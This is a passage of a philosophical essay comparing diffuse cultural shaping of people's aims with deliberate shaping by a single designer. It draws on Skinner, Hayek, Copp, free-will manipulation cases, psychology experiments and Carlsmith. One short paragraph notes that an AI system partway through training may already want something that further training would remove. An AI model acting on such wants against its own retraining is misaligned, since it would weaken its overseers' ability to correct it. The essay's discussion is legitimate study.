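# Diffuse Cultural Influence and Intentional Shaping by a Single Agent

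## The claim that all aims come from others, and the reply to it

People take most of their aims from other people. An aim here is a goal, value or project that guides how a person lives, such as raising children in a faith, becoming a surgeon, keeping one's word or owning a house with a garden. Parents, teachers, friends, clergy, novelists and advertisers all influence these aims, and most of them don't coordinate with one another. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued over whether this dependence should trouble anyone, and whether it makes a moral difference when one agent deliberately shapes people's aims, as a whole society ordinarily does without a plan.

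Diffuse influence is the shaping of a person's aims by many people and institutions, none of which plans the overall result. A designer is a single agent that chooses another person's aims and acts to instill them. Most people tolerate diffuse influence but object to a designer, and these attitudes may be inconsistent. The issue now extends to AI systems that help people decide what to pursue. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts setting goals, as well as reaching them, as part of being in control.

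### Influence, manipulation and autonomy

Influence, the widest term, covers anything people or institutions do that changes what someone believes, wants or does, whether or not anyone meant the change. Rational persuasion is influence by giving reasons. Coercion is influence by force, or by threats so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the target to refuse.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether the manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning, tricks the target into a faulty belief or emotion, or applies pressure that falls short of coercion. Each account misses some cases. Nagging, for example, doesn't fit the second account because it involves no trickery, and the third leaves out misdirection that applies no pressure. A rough working definition is influence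 that works through deception, pressure or a known weakness rather than through reasons the target could assess. Manipulation in this sense is much milder than the wholesale reprogramming of minds that writers on free will also call manipulation.

The encyclopedia's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy, or self-government, into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values that move a person are in some sense her own, often because she has reflected on them and endorses them. Some philosophers add a condition about how she came to want what she wants. Others go further and require substantive independence, meaning that other people do not constrain her in forming her plans. Very few people would count as autonomous under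 a strict enough version of that requirement.

### The argument

The case against treating designers as special has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone's aims have outside origins, mostly in other people.
2. Aims that come from a culture can still be a person's own.
3. So an outside origin cannot be what makes aims from a designer objectionable.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, guessed that innate wants are limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, attributed even self-knowledge to culture, by which he meant all the variables affecting a person that other people arrange. In his account, people become introspective because others keep asking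 them what they are doing and why.

That last point raises a problem for the second premise. If other people also supply the habit of self-examination, then a person who inspects her aims and approves of them may only be applying one part of her upbringing to another. The philosopher David Copp (2007) responds to this problem in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*. Copp defines values as stable concerns, ends and policies that a person ties to her self-esteem, so that she thinks better of herself when she lives up to them and worse when she fails. An autonomous person governs her life by her values and can reconsider them. Outside any society, she would have hardly any values. She would lack, for example, the concept of friendship and any settled policy of pursuing it, and need would drive most of what she did. (Copp offers this as a generalization that allows exceptions, just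 as it is true that fish eggs develop into fish although predators eat most of them.) Upbringing therefore takes no autonomy away from a small child, who has none yet, and produces an agent who can later have some.

Copp's reasoning seems good enough to support the premise, which is only that aims from a culture *can* be a person's own. It does not show that every upbringing leaves an adult able to reconsider what she learned, and defenders of substantive independence will say that many upbringings do not.

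Copp also gives the most direct support for the conclusion. If engineers build a robot and deliberately implant a set of values in it before switching it on, those values come entirely from others. Copp thinks the robot might still be autonomous if it then governs its life by them and meets any other conditions for autonomy.

So the argument works, but it shows only that an aim isn't objectionable merely because it came from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation illustrates how people infer too much from this kind of argument. Passengers on a packed subway car will inevitably jostle one another, but this does not entitle Jones to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Some defenders of nudges, which are deliberate small changes in how people meet a choice, make the same mistake. They reason that because someone has to present every choice in some way,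 picking the presentation on purpose cannot be manipulative. A critic of designers can accept both premises and the conclusion of the argument about origin and still object, provided she can name something other than origin that is wrong.

### The reply

The usual reply is that diffuse influence differs morally from shaping by a designer, even if both come from outside the person. Hayek's essay contains both the claim and an early version of this reply. He was responding to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that wants created by producers cannot be urgent. Hayek objected that by this reasoning literature is worthless, since nobody wanted novels before anyone wrote them. He added that producers' efforts are "joint but uncoordinated", that each is one influence among many, and that the consumer still chooses among competing offers. He conceded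 that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could determine what people will want.

The concession is revealing. Hayek thought a learned want no worse for being learned, and yet he also needed it to be true that nobody was in a position to dictate it. What exactly was he relying on? The reply bundles at least six claims about diffuse influence:

- No one intends the overall result.
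- The sources are many.
- The sources conflict, so that some people discourage what others urge.
- No one watches how a person is turning out and adjusts the pressure when she resists.
- She can answer back, by arguing with the people who influence her, by leaving them, or by changing their minds.
- No one has power over the whole, to use on her at will.

In a large modern city all six are roughly true at once, which is probably why people confuse them, but some can be true without the others. Many sources may agree with one another. People may also correct a dissenter towards a standard that nobody planned, as Skinner describes. A group punishes lying and theft for obvious reasons. Since wrongdoers always depart from the group's normal behaviour, its members come to dislike any departure, and end up scolding people for odd clothes and bad table manners. Everyone who learns to conform then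 judges others by the same standard, so the custom continues without anyone having designed it.

Skinner rejected the idea that an unplanned culture is better for being unplanned. "Why should the design of a culture be left so largely to accident?" he asked. He thought that anyone who refuses control leaves it to others. He had in mind the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried not to steer his patients because he believed they held the solutions to their problems within themselves. Skinner argued that parents, churches, schools and employers had put those solutions there, or had failed to. In a later passage, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, he added that unplanned cultures have failed too.

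This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the lack of a plan as a merit in itself. It does not weaken the other five claims, and Skinner partly agreed with the one about plurality. He thought that spreading control among agencies with little in common gave some protection against despotism.

Skinner also explained why designers attract so much more hostility than customs do. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he wrote that people direct the struggle for freedom mainly at those who deliberately make them suffer, so the literature of freedom has stock villains such as tyrants, priests and domineering parents. Because resistance depends on people noticing that something hurts, he thought the real threat was a form of slavery designed so well that no slave revolts. A defender of design could instead use his explanation to explain away the reply, on the grounds that a designer gives people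 somebody to fight and a custom does not.

### Three questions about shaping

Part of the difficulty is that "objectionable" can mean that the aims are not the person's own, that the influencer acts wrongly, or that the social arrangement is bad. One of these can be true without the others.

Copp's example of Mr. Lonely, an unhappy man whom a religious cult befriends, suggests that a person's ownership of his aims can be impaired without anyone wronging him. In one version, the members manipulate him into sharing their values by subtly threatening to withdraw their acceptance. In another, they have no such intention, and neither they nor he realize how much pressure he is under. Copp thinks Mr. Lonely's autonomy may suffer here too, because his values change without his exercising any control over the change. In a third version, he sees what joining will do to him, wants to belong, and lets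 it happen, and Copp finds no loss of autonomy.

An influencer can also do wrong without any clear loss of autonomy for the target. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is wavering, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend has arguably protected her self-government, but an honest way of doing so would still have been better. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with autonomy, since the manipulator normally leaves the target to make her own choice. Her critics reply that false beliefs and pressure do reduce autonomy in some sense. Either way, showing that an influencer behaved badly does not settle whether the target's resulting aims are her own.

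We may be able to judge an arrangement without finding anyone to blame for it. Skinner describes how Americans once controlled the sexual behaviour of unmarried women. Families, churches, schools and the law all took part, through chaperones, enforced ignorance and shame, and he thought the resulting repression often lasted into marriage and spoiled it. No one designed the whole system, and many of the parents presumably meant well. An arrangement can also be bad even if everyone in it has aims of their own. Skinner objected to the totalitarian state partly because one mistake by a single controlling agency may destroy the entire culture. That risk would be just as great if every citizen sincerely endorsed what the state had taught.

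*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) measures how strongly people feel that goals an AI system wrote for them are their own, separately from how well formed the goals are. This helps predict whether people will act on the goals, but it doesn't establish that the goals are their own, because a skilful enough designer could produce the feeling of ownership along with the aim.

### Four test cases

Four imaginary upbringings allow the properties in the reply to be varied separately. They differ in how many sources a person's aims have and whether those sources have a plan for her.

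| | No plan for her aims | A plan for her aims |
|---|---|---|
| Many sources | The mixed town | The rival persuaders |
| One source | The one-tradition village | The single designer |

In the mixed town, a girl grows up among believers and atheists, shopkeepers and trade unionists, and a grandmother from another country. They praise and blame her for different things, much as the family and friends of an immigrant's child do in Skinner's account, and none of them has planned how she should turn out.

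In the one-tradition village, everybody lives by the same customs and nobody questions them. A woman who grows up there learns these customs from neighbours who pass on what they received. They did not select the customs for her or for any other purpose.

Churches, political parties and advertisers compete to persuade her. Each knows exactly what it would like her to want, but none can stop the others from reaching her.

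The tutor in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile*, which Skinner quotes, is a literary model for the single designer. The tutor arranges everything around the boy, who believes throughout that he is in charge. Rousseau advises that the boy should do only what he wants, but "he ought to want to do only what you ...".

Comparing the cases shows which property explains why the pupil's aims fail to be his own. If the girl in the village is no better able to question her aims than Rousseau's pupil is, the tutor's plan cannot be the explanation, because she has the same trouble and nobody planned her upbringing. The absence of any alternative would be the better explanation. If the pupil seems worse off than the girl, although each has only one source of aims, the plan must be adding something. The rival persuaders also act intentionally, so anyone who finds them tolerable and the tutor intolerable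 cannot be objecting to intention alone.

Only two properties vary across the table, so the others have to be varied within a single case. For example, village elders may listen to complaints or shun the people who make them, and a tutor may start an upbringing and leave, or stay and correct every departure from it. Intention may matter only where no rival contests it. Different properties may also settle different questions, with plurality bearing on whether the arrangement is bad and intention on whether anyone acted wrongly.

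No real society fits entirely into one category, either. Much of any actual culture is shaped deliberately, through what Skinner lists as religious commandments, laws, constitutions, experimental curricula and books on child care. Hayek noted that public schools try to give children a taste for literature, and he saw nothing wrong with this. Even an unquestioned village custom may have begun as one person's project, since a strong leader's quirks can become law and a saint's methods of self-control can become a church's practice. Where influence is diffuse, nobody plans the whole culture, but any number of people may plan parts of it.

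The contrast with a designer is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much of a person's life any one plan covers and how well the planner can enforce it. Both can change while the number of institutions stays the same. Skinner observed that rival cigarette companies mostly cancel out one another's advertising as long as they are competing over brands. He expected a much larger effect if they spent the same money on getting people to smoke more cigarettes of any kind, and noted that some industries already pooled their advertising this way.

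## Whether a designer's intention matters when the result is the same

The most obvious difference between a culture and a designer is that the designer intends a person to turn out a certain way. To find out whether this intention matters by itself, we need to compare people who end up with the same aims and abilities, some because another agent intended it and some by luck. Philosophers who write about free will have invented many such cases.

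These philosophers mostly ask whether a person is morally responsible for an act, meaning that she deserves praise or blame for it. This question is close to, but not the same as, whether her aims are her own. If she isn't responsible for acting on her deepest values, one natural explanation is that those values are not really hers. John Martin Fischer, whose view is described in De Marco and Cyr's survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, thinks that people's reactions to such cases track autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous.

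### Sally, Natalie, Ernie and Bernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a killer called Chuck. When he was young, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but wasn't wholehearted about it, and he freely set out to become wholehearted. He succeeded, and he later stalked and killed a homeless man.

Sweet Sally was one of the kindest people alive when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced her values with those of someone named Chuck, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but after thinking it over she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon. Sally and Chuck have the same values and may reason equally well, but many people would blame only Chuck for acting on them.

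Chuck is a poor comparison for testing whether intention matters, because he also made himself what he is. De Marco and Cyr (2024) offer a better one in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Natalie was as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her overnight in much the same way. She too wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. In a natural-force case like hers, an accident of nature produces the change that a manipulator would have produced.

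In another of Mele's cases, Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She knows both completely and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform the act that causes it. Bernie is exactly like Ernie and does the same thing, but his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Neither man loses any values, but many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all.

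Together the cases vary two things independently:

| | Someone intended the result | No one intended it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's values were overwritten | Sally | Natalie |
| There were no earlier values to overwrite | Ernie | Bernie |

Intention seems to make no difference in the top row, because anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie. The cases in the bottom row differ only in intention.

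### Bypassing views and manipulator-focused views

On a bypassing view, a change makes a person less free or responsible when it bypasses her capacity to assess, endorse and keep her values, whatever caused the change. This explains both Sally's case and Natalie's. It can't explain Ernie's, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass.

On a manipulator-focused view, a person is less free or responsible because another agent's will produced the change. This view gives Sally and Ernie the same excuse but does not excuse Natalie. Some defenders of such views readily accept that Natalie is responsible for the murder.

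Bypassing can't be enough to remove responsibility, because it probably happens to everyone all the time. Mele's example is Carl, who has given up snacks for six months. Suppose a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one resistible urge to snack each day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl has urges like this anyway, and Mele finds it implausible that his responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the manipulator caused the urge.

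Mele therefore limits the excuse to people in Sally's position. De Marco (2022) sets out the conditions in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. For years, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values. A recent bypassing then changed them suddenly and radically, without her consent, and made the act attractive to her. The change left her either unable to do otherwise or able to do so only because of values it had given her. Sally meets all of these conditions, and none of them requires a manipulator.

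In *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer (2011) resolves the conflict by rejecting the common verdict about Ernie. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with quite specific intentions about what will follow. Fischer considers those intentions completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does as an adult thirty years later.

### Which intentions could count

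Robyn Waller has stated one manipulator-focused view with some precision. On Waller's account, a person deserves less praise or blame for an act than she otherwise would if:

1. another agent effectively intends her to do it,
2. that agent brings it about by intervening, and
3. she did not intentionally cause the agent to have this intention.

An intention is effective, at a minimum, if the intended act occurs. The requirement to intervene excludes Harry Frankfurt's famous examples, in which a neuroscientist secretly monitors a man's brain, ready to step in if he is about to choose wrongly, but never has to. The man seems fully responsible for a choice he made unaided.

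Diana meets the conditions with respect to Ernie, and nobody meets them with respect to Bernie. But a friend who tells a cranky Carl to eat a Snickers also meets them with respect to Carl. Waller accepts that Carl may deserve very slightly less blame. De Marco and Cyr reply that the account provides no way to make Carl's excuse slight and Ernie's large. Waller answers that Diana's intention has a much wider scope, because it dictates everything Ernie does. De Marco and Cyr respond that Diana could care about only one of Ernie's acts and be indifferent to the rest of his life.

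The objection is more damaging to the view that intention distinguishes a designer from a culture. A mother who intends her son to keep a promise, and gets him to, meets all three conditions. So does the village elder who gets a girl to attend a festival, and so does any of the rival advertisers whose campaign works. Ordinary upbringing consists largely of people intentionally influencing children and succeeding. The scope of his plan might still distinguish Rousseau's tutor from the mixed town, but then scope would matter more than intention.

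Eric Christian Barnes explains the loss of freedom as a loss of creativity. On his view, a fully free person must be able, at least in a possible world close to the actual one, to act in some way that her community has not communicated to her. Someone communicates an idea to her by grasping it, intending her to grasp it, and doing something that passes it on. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes how he develops, though De Marco and Cyr can't see how building a zygote communicates anything. By Barnes's condition, children whose village had taught them every course of action within their reach would also be less than fully free, even if no one had planned their lives.

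Marcela Herdova argues instead that Ernie is Diana's tool, and lists features that typically make one person the tool of another. The user covertly ensures that he acts in certain ways, has a stake in his doing so, and could have had him do something else if she had wanted. She either goes around his reasoning or arranges for it to suit her. He has no comparable influence over her. Herdova does not insist on any single feature, and holds that enough of them together reduce or remove his responsibility. (Gideon Yaffe, and Oisín Deery with Eddy Nahmias, rely more on how firmly the manipulator controls the outcome, which is a different property from intending it.)

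### Results that nobody intended

De Marco and Cyr test these accounts with cases in which the psychologists' plan goes wrong. In Extra Killing, another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of George's body, and she kills him too because, with her new character, she leaves no witnesses. The psychologists had planned only George's death and could not have foreseen Henry's. In Wrong Killing, they make a small mistake and Sally kills Henry instead of George. In Wrong Manipulee, they mean to alter a woman named Hallie so that she murders her neighbour Steve, but they have the wrong address and alter Sally, who murders George.

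Anyone who excuses Sally in the original story will surely excuse her in these. Yet no one effectively intended any of these killings, as Waller requires, or tried to communicate them, as Barnes requires. Herdova's list is little better. In Extra Killing, at most two of its features remain: the psychologists could have had Sally do something else, and she has no influence over them. Both also hold for the man whose neuroscientist never steps in.

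The weaker view that the excuse grows as the act comes closer to what the manipulator intended still gives the wrong answer for Wrong Manipulee. Almost nothing in that case matches the plan, yet Sally seems just as blameless as before. De Marco and Cyr add a version in which the psychologists who rewired Sally only wanted somebody to bake a nice pie for a neighbour, but she commits a murder. It would be odd if their harmless intention made her more to blame for it.

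These examples are good evidence that intention doesn't explain Sally. They are weaker evidence about Ernie, since they all begin by overwriting an adult's values, which a bypassing view accounts for. A cleaner test would vary Diana's intention but keep the zygote the same. Suppose she makes a slip in assembling the zygote, and the man who grows from it does something she never wanted. Now suppose she wanted exactly that act and assembled an identical zygote to bring it about. On Waller's account, only the second man has an excuse, although both have the same brain, live the same life and think the same thoughts. It is hard to believe that the second man owns his aims any less.

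A defender can reply that some properties do depend on history in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of a dollar bill, which is genuine only if the government produced it by the proper means, so even a perfect copy is fake. The defender would still need to explain why owning an aim should depend on history as being a genuine dollar bill does.

### Pereboom's four cases

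Derk Pereboom uses the same kind of comparison to argue that no one is responsible for anything in a deterministic universe. He is arguing against compatibilism, the view that freedom and responsibility can coexist with determinism. He describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In each version, Plum meets the usual compatibilist requirements for responsibility. For example, he responds to reasons, and his desires agree with his attitudes about which desires to act on.

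1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to produce the decision to kill.
2. The manipulators program Plum in advance, and he lives a seemingly normal life until the day of the murder.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society, which instils the same tendencies in him from early childhood through his youth.
4. Plum develops normally in a deterministic world, and ends up with the same tendencies without any manipulators.

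Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary world either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that in every case Plum's act traces back entirely to conditions beyond his control.

In the third case, a culture replaces the individual designer, and this could happen in two ways. The elders might deliberately train Plum to be ruthless, in which case he resembles Rousseau's pupil. Or everyone around him might be selfish, and he picks it up as the girl in the one-tradition village picks up her customs. Someone who thinks the elders' intention excuses Plum has to say that he loses his excuse in the second version, even though Plum himself could be the same in both and his upbringing equally early, thorough and hard to question.

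Real cases also suggest that people make allowances for a bad upbringing without asking whether anyone planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Gary Watson's 1987 essay on Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with astounding callousness. Harris's life had consisted almost entirely of abuse and cruelty, youth detention centres and then adult prisons, though nobody had set out to make him a murderer. Watson thought that anyone who learns of this history has reason to feel ambivalent about blaming Harris, but he did not suggest that it had left Harris incapable of responsible action.

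Xiaofei Liu adapts Pereboom's case to remove the manipulators. In Liu's version, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals from a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals are random, but they happen to give him the character, values and reasoning of an ordinary person who decides to kill White. Liu argues that this Plum doesn't differ in any important way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, and so is responsible.

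De Marco replies that the answer depends on what the signals do. They can't be the only causes of Plum's thoughts, or he wouldn't be reasoning. If Plum was a decent man and the signals suddenly replace his values, he has the same excuse as Natalie. If they only nudge him now and then, Mele's conditions don't excuse him, just as they don't excuse Carl. Knowing where the machine came from doesn't help in either case. The same approach seems right for the egoistic society, where we would ask how far Plum's training left him able to reconsider what it taught him.

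Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from the ordinary case. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that ordinary Plum is responsible, and should therefore be agnostic about him. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should be agnostic about the Plum with the button as well. McKenna supports this with real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. Most of us treat a new father's devotion to his child as his own, even if it arrived overnight and displaced much of what he used to care about, and a bypassing view has to allow for that.

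### Bob, and people who already have aims

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a person created for his values is no weaker or less free as a result. Carlsmith imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who wants to maximize paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and would be glad to exist. Whichever one he creates will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. Carlsmith chooses Bob because he wants the machine to make joy and can predict that Bob will use it that way. C. S. Lewis, whom the essay is answering, would have considered Bob weaker for having been chosen this way, but Carlsmith concludes that "Bob is as free as any of us."

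Carlsmith's main reason is that nothing constrains Bob. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he could make paperclips if he wanted to, but he doesn't want to. Carlsmith then asks readers to suppose that a powerful being created them because they would come to favour their current goals. He asks whether they would be any less free to quit their jobs or join the circus, since their brains, bodies and surroundings could be exactly the same with or without such a being. If a designer did affect freedom, a person would have to search the whole of the past for one before she knew whether she was free.

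This is persuasive about Bob, as Copp's similar treatment of the robot was, but it is much harder to accept about someone who already has aims. Suppose an intruder rewires Alice's brain in the night so that she loves joy. In the morning she may be just like Bob. If freedom depends only on a person's present brain, body and surroundings, she is exactly as free as he is, and Sally is as free as Chuck.

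Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone an entirely new character, that person is responsible for the conduct it leads to. He thought it made no difference whether natural forces or other people's designs had produced the character.

Carlsmith treats rewiring Alice as very different from creating Bob, because Alice already has values she doesn't want to lose, whereas Bob had no earlier wishes to override. This explains how rewiring wrongs the old Alice, but leaves open whether the new Alice's love of joy is her own.

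Most real shaping falls between the two. Carlsmith points out that a small child has no settled outlook for a parent to consult, and is partly clay and partly an agent. Adults remain partly clay too. Rousseau's pupil would then start out much like Bob and become more like Alice every year, as he acquires aims that the tutor could change only by overriding them. Carlsmith sees the same problem in AI. Some people who want to give AI systems human values say they are creating a Bob, but training repeatedly alters an existing system, and partway through training that system may already want something that the next alteration would remove.

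### What people judge when researchers vary the intention

Philosophers' reactions to invented murders are weak evidence, but psychologists have tested similar cases on larger groups. *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) reports five studies of American participants recruited online. In the first, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores, after which starving industrial workers raid a village and kill innocent people. The government causes the destruction on purpose to provoke the attack in one version, and by accident in the other. In both versions, the workers know nothing of the government's aims.

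Agreement that the workers deserved blame averaged 4.35 when the government intended the raid and 5.32 when it didn't. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations) was 0.62, conventionally a medium effect. A follow-up with 334 people kept the government's plot fixed and varied only whether the workers attacked the intended village or a different one. Agreement averaged 3.89 for the intended village and 4.27 for the other, a smaller effect of 0.22.

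Phillips and Shaw then looked for the reason and found that people blamed the workers less the more they thought the government had *made* them attack. Thinking worse of the government did not explain the effect, and people did not think the workers faced a harder situation when the government had acted on purpose. In the final study, with 300 people and four stories, participants rated the situation as equally influential either way.

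Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, examined manipulation in more detail. They ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, using six stories. In one story, a tourist on top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman leaps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man. Participants rated responsibility, free will, blame and causation on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

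The businessman's score did not differ significantly according to whether a person rather than an animal or object had set things off, whether the person had acted deliberately, or whether the person had foreseen the businessman's reaction. Intending the reaction lowered the average score slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, and accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings once other factors were set aside. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score was 4.87 if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead and 5.44 if the tourist had only foreseen the death.

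Bypassing had a far larger effect. In the last experiment, the tourist always intended the killing. He either dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill than be scalded, or dropped a pill that made the businessman want to kill. Businessmen who meant to kill scored an average of 5.42 with the nut and 3.63 with the pill. Overall, bypassing accounted for about 13% of the variation. A businessman who meant to kill scored below the midpoint of the scale, on average, only when the tourist had drugged him.

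Even the small effects may not come from manipulation. Murray and Lombrozo found that the businessman's intentions could also lower the tourist's score, even though the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. The effects in the two directions were about the same size, except in the experiments involving bypassing. People may simply assign each person a little less responsibility when someone else wanted the same outcome.

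De Marco and Cyr doubt that either paper counts against their intuitions. They say that the differences in blame Phillips and Shaw found for accidental results were small, and that none of the stories involved a radical reversal of character like Sally's. They also point out that Murray and Lombrozo's comparison between a manipulator and a natural force changes two things at once. The manipulated businessman swallows a drug that transforms what he wants, while the one who reacts to a pigeon's dropped nut was already someone who would kill to avoid being scalded.

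That criticism is correct, and the missing experiment is one in which the drug falls into the coffee by chance. The nearest substitute is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo summarize. Feltz tested all four of Pereboom's cases and found that people rated each one significantly differently, including the case of cultural training. People also made less allowance for someone influenced by a brain tumour than for someone influenced by a manipulator. So people may not judge Natalie quite as they judge Sally, contrary to what most philosophers expect. Those judgments could still be mistaken, particularly if people infer "he made her do it" from "he intended it".

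### Ownership, wrongdoing and the arrangement

A designer's intention alone therefore makes little or no difference to whether a person's aims are their own. If Rousseau's pupil owns his aims less than the village girl owns hers, the reason must be something the tutor did, such as hiding his control or keeping other people away, rather than just the tutor's wish to produce a certain kind of boy.

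Intention does matter to whether the influencer acted wrongly. Sally has every reason to resent the psychologists, but Natalie can't resent the storm. In Phillips and Shaw's first study, participants blamed the government more for a planned raid (6.27) than for an accidental one (5.05). Intention may also affect who is entitled to complain. Patrick Todd argues that a manipulator has no standing to blame the person he manipulated, and takes this as evidence that determinism rules out blame. *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* defends compatibilism against him. Whoever is right, it would be strange for Diana to reproach Ernie for doing what she created him to do, but not for his victim to reproach him.

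Still, intending to change someone's values is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing wrong. In another of De Marco and Cyr's cases, a man is driving a value-altering machine to his next target, unaware that it is switched on. When he hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the machine changes the values of a stranger on a passing bus. He did not mean to change her, but he wronged her through carelessness. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that permanently makes him kind if the Nazi is about to kill five children and there is no other way to stop him. He would not allow the same dart for a woman peacefully stacking paperclips in her backyard. The shooter intends to change someone's values in both cases, but has a justification only in the first, where the dart saves the children. For less drastic influence, Carlsmith considers whether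 people consent, understand what they are getting into, and can decline.

Carlsmith imagines a dictator who populates the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. By the argument about Bob, each of them is free. The same population would be just as uniform if it had arisen by chance, but it would have no dictator to obey, and Carlsmith notes that domination and oppression require both someone who imposes them and someone who is subjected to them.

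## Designers who monitor and correct

Rousseau's tutor watches his pupil, notices when the boy is departing from the plan, and rearranges his surroundings until he is back on it. The storm that changed Natalie did none of this. Some philosophers therefore think that designers matter because of how firmly they control the result. On this view, intention matters only indirectly, because people who want a particular result usually correct departures from it.

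### Fewer lives

Gideon Yaffe defends such a view in a 2003 paper on indoctrination, which De Marco and Cyr discuss. He imagines someone who, like the foundling Kaspar Hauser, has lived in a dark room since early childhood. His captor wants to make him docile so that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another prisoner undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune, without anyone intending to make him docile. The two men may end up equally meek. But if the captor's prisoner had started to become rebellious, the captor would have corrected him, whereas nobody would have stopped the other man from becoming a rebel. Yaffe says that "fewer lives are available" to the captor's prisoner.

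Yaffe uses the term "tracking" for the way the captor monitors the prisoner's development and corrects departures from the intended result. The captor tracks the prisoner's pattern of response to reasons, meaning which facts the prisoner treats as reasons and how far they move him to act. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, retells another of Yaffe's examples, in which two people give money to the cult leader David Koresh. One believes he is the messiah after spending a weekend at his compound, and the other has read in her tea leaves that he is trustworthy. The tea reader may refuse his next request if she loses faith in tea leaves, but if the convert begins to doubt, Koresh will try to restore her belief.

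Yaffe's view requires the power to correct but not intention, which is just the usual reason for using that power. Two variations show this. A monarch might be determined to stop anyone from rescuing the prisoner but have too little control over his servants to do it, and Yaffe thinks this monarch does not take away the prisoner's freedom. A robotic tutor could track a pupil without being able to intend anything, a possibility that matters more now that AI systems remember their users and adapt to them.

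Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, thinks Yaffe is nearly right but describes the loss wrongly. Yaffe says manipulators limit our options, but Garnett objects that people don't normally choose their motives, so a rebellious character was never one of the prisoner's options. For Garnett, the lost possibilities help to measure how far one person is subject to another's will. A person's subjection increases with how strongly she would reject the other person's intention, how much his influence raises the chance of the result, and how specific that result is. Getting her to stay in her room subjects her to his will more than getting her to stay in the country.

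### Five stages

An invented example shows how much correction can achieve. Suppose a girl's upbringing has five stages, and at each one she has a 0.7 chance of staying on the path to taking over the family farm. If she leaves the path and nobody brings her back, she ends up doing something else. In a blind process, where nobody corrects anything, she therefore becomes a farmer with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

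Suppose a designer wants her to farm and repairs 90 percent of her departures. At each stage, his repairs raise her chance of staying on the path from 0.7 to 0.97. Her chance of becoming a farmer is then 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, and the combined probability of all her other possible lives falls from 0.83 to 0.14. Most of those lives are now very unlikely, but none is impossible, so "fewer lives" is exact only for a designer who never fails.

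A girl in a remote valley where farming is the only work might also have a 0.97 chance of staying on the path at every stage with nobody correcting her, so a high probability alone does not show tracking. The two cases differ when circumstances change. Suppose that at the third stage a stranger's stories about the sea lower the girl's chance of staying on the path without help to 0.5. In the valley, her overall chance of becoming a farmer drops from 0.86 to 0.44. The designer also corrects nine-tenths of the extra departures, so his pupil's chance drops only to 0.84.

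### Finding the source of an act

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have turned this sort of resistance to disturbance into a general account of where an act comes from. They start from interventionism, a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and leaving everything else alone, would change the second. Every act has many causes in this sense. Deery and Nahmias pick out one of them as its causal source, namely the variable with the strongest invariance relation to the act. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate the two things that make such a relation strong:

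- **Reliability.** With background conditions held fixed, the cause predicts the effect across a wide range of changes to the cause itself. An expert darts player's aim is reliable, because if she had aimed elsewhere the dart would have landed elsewhere.
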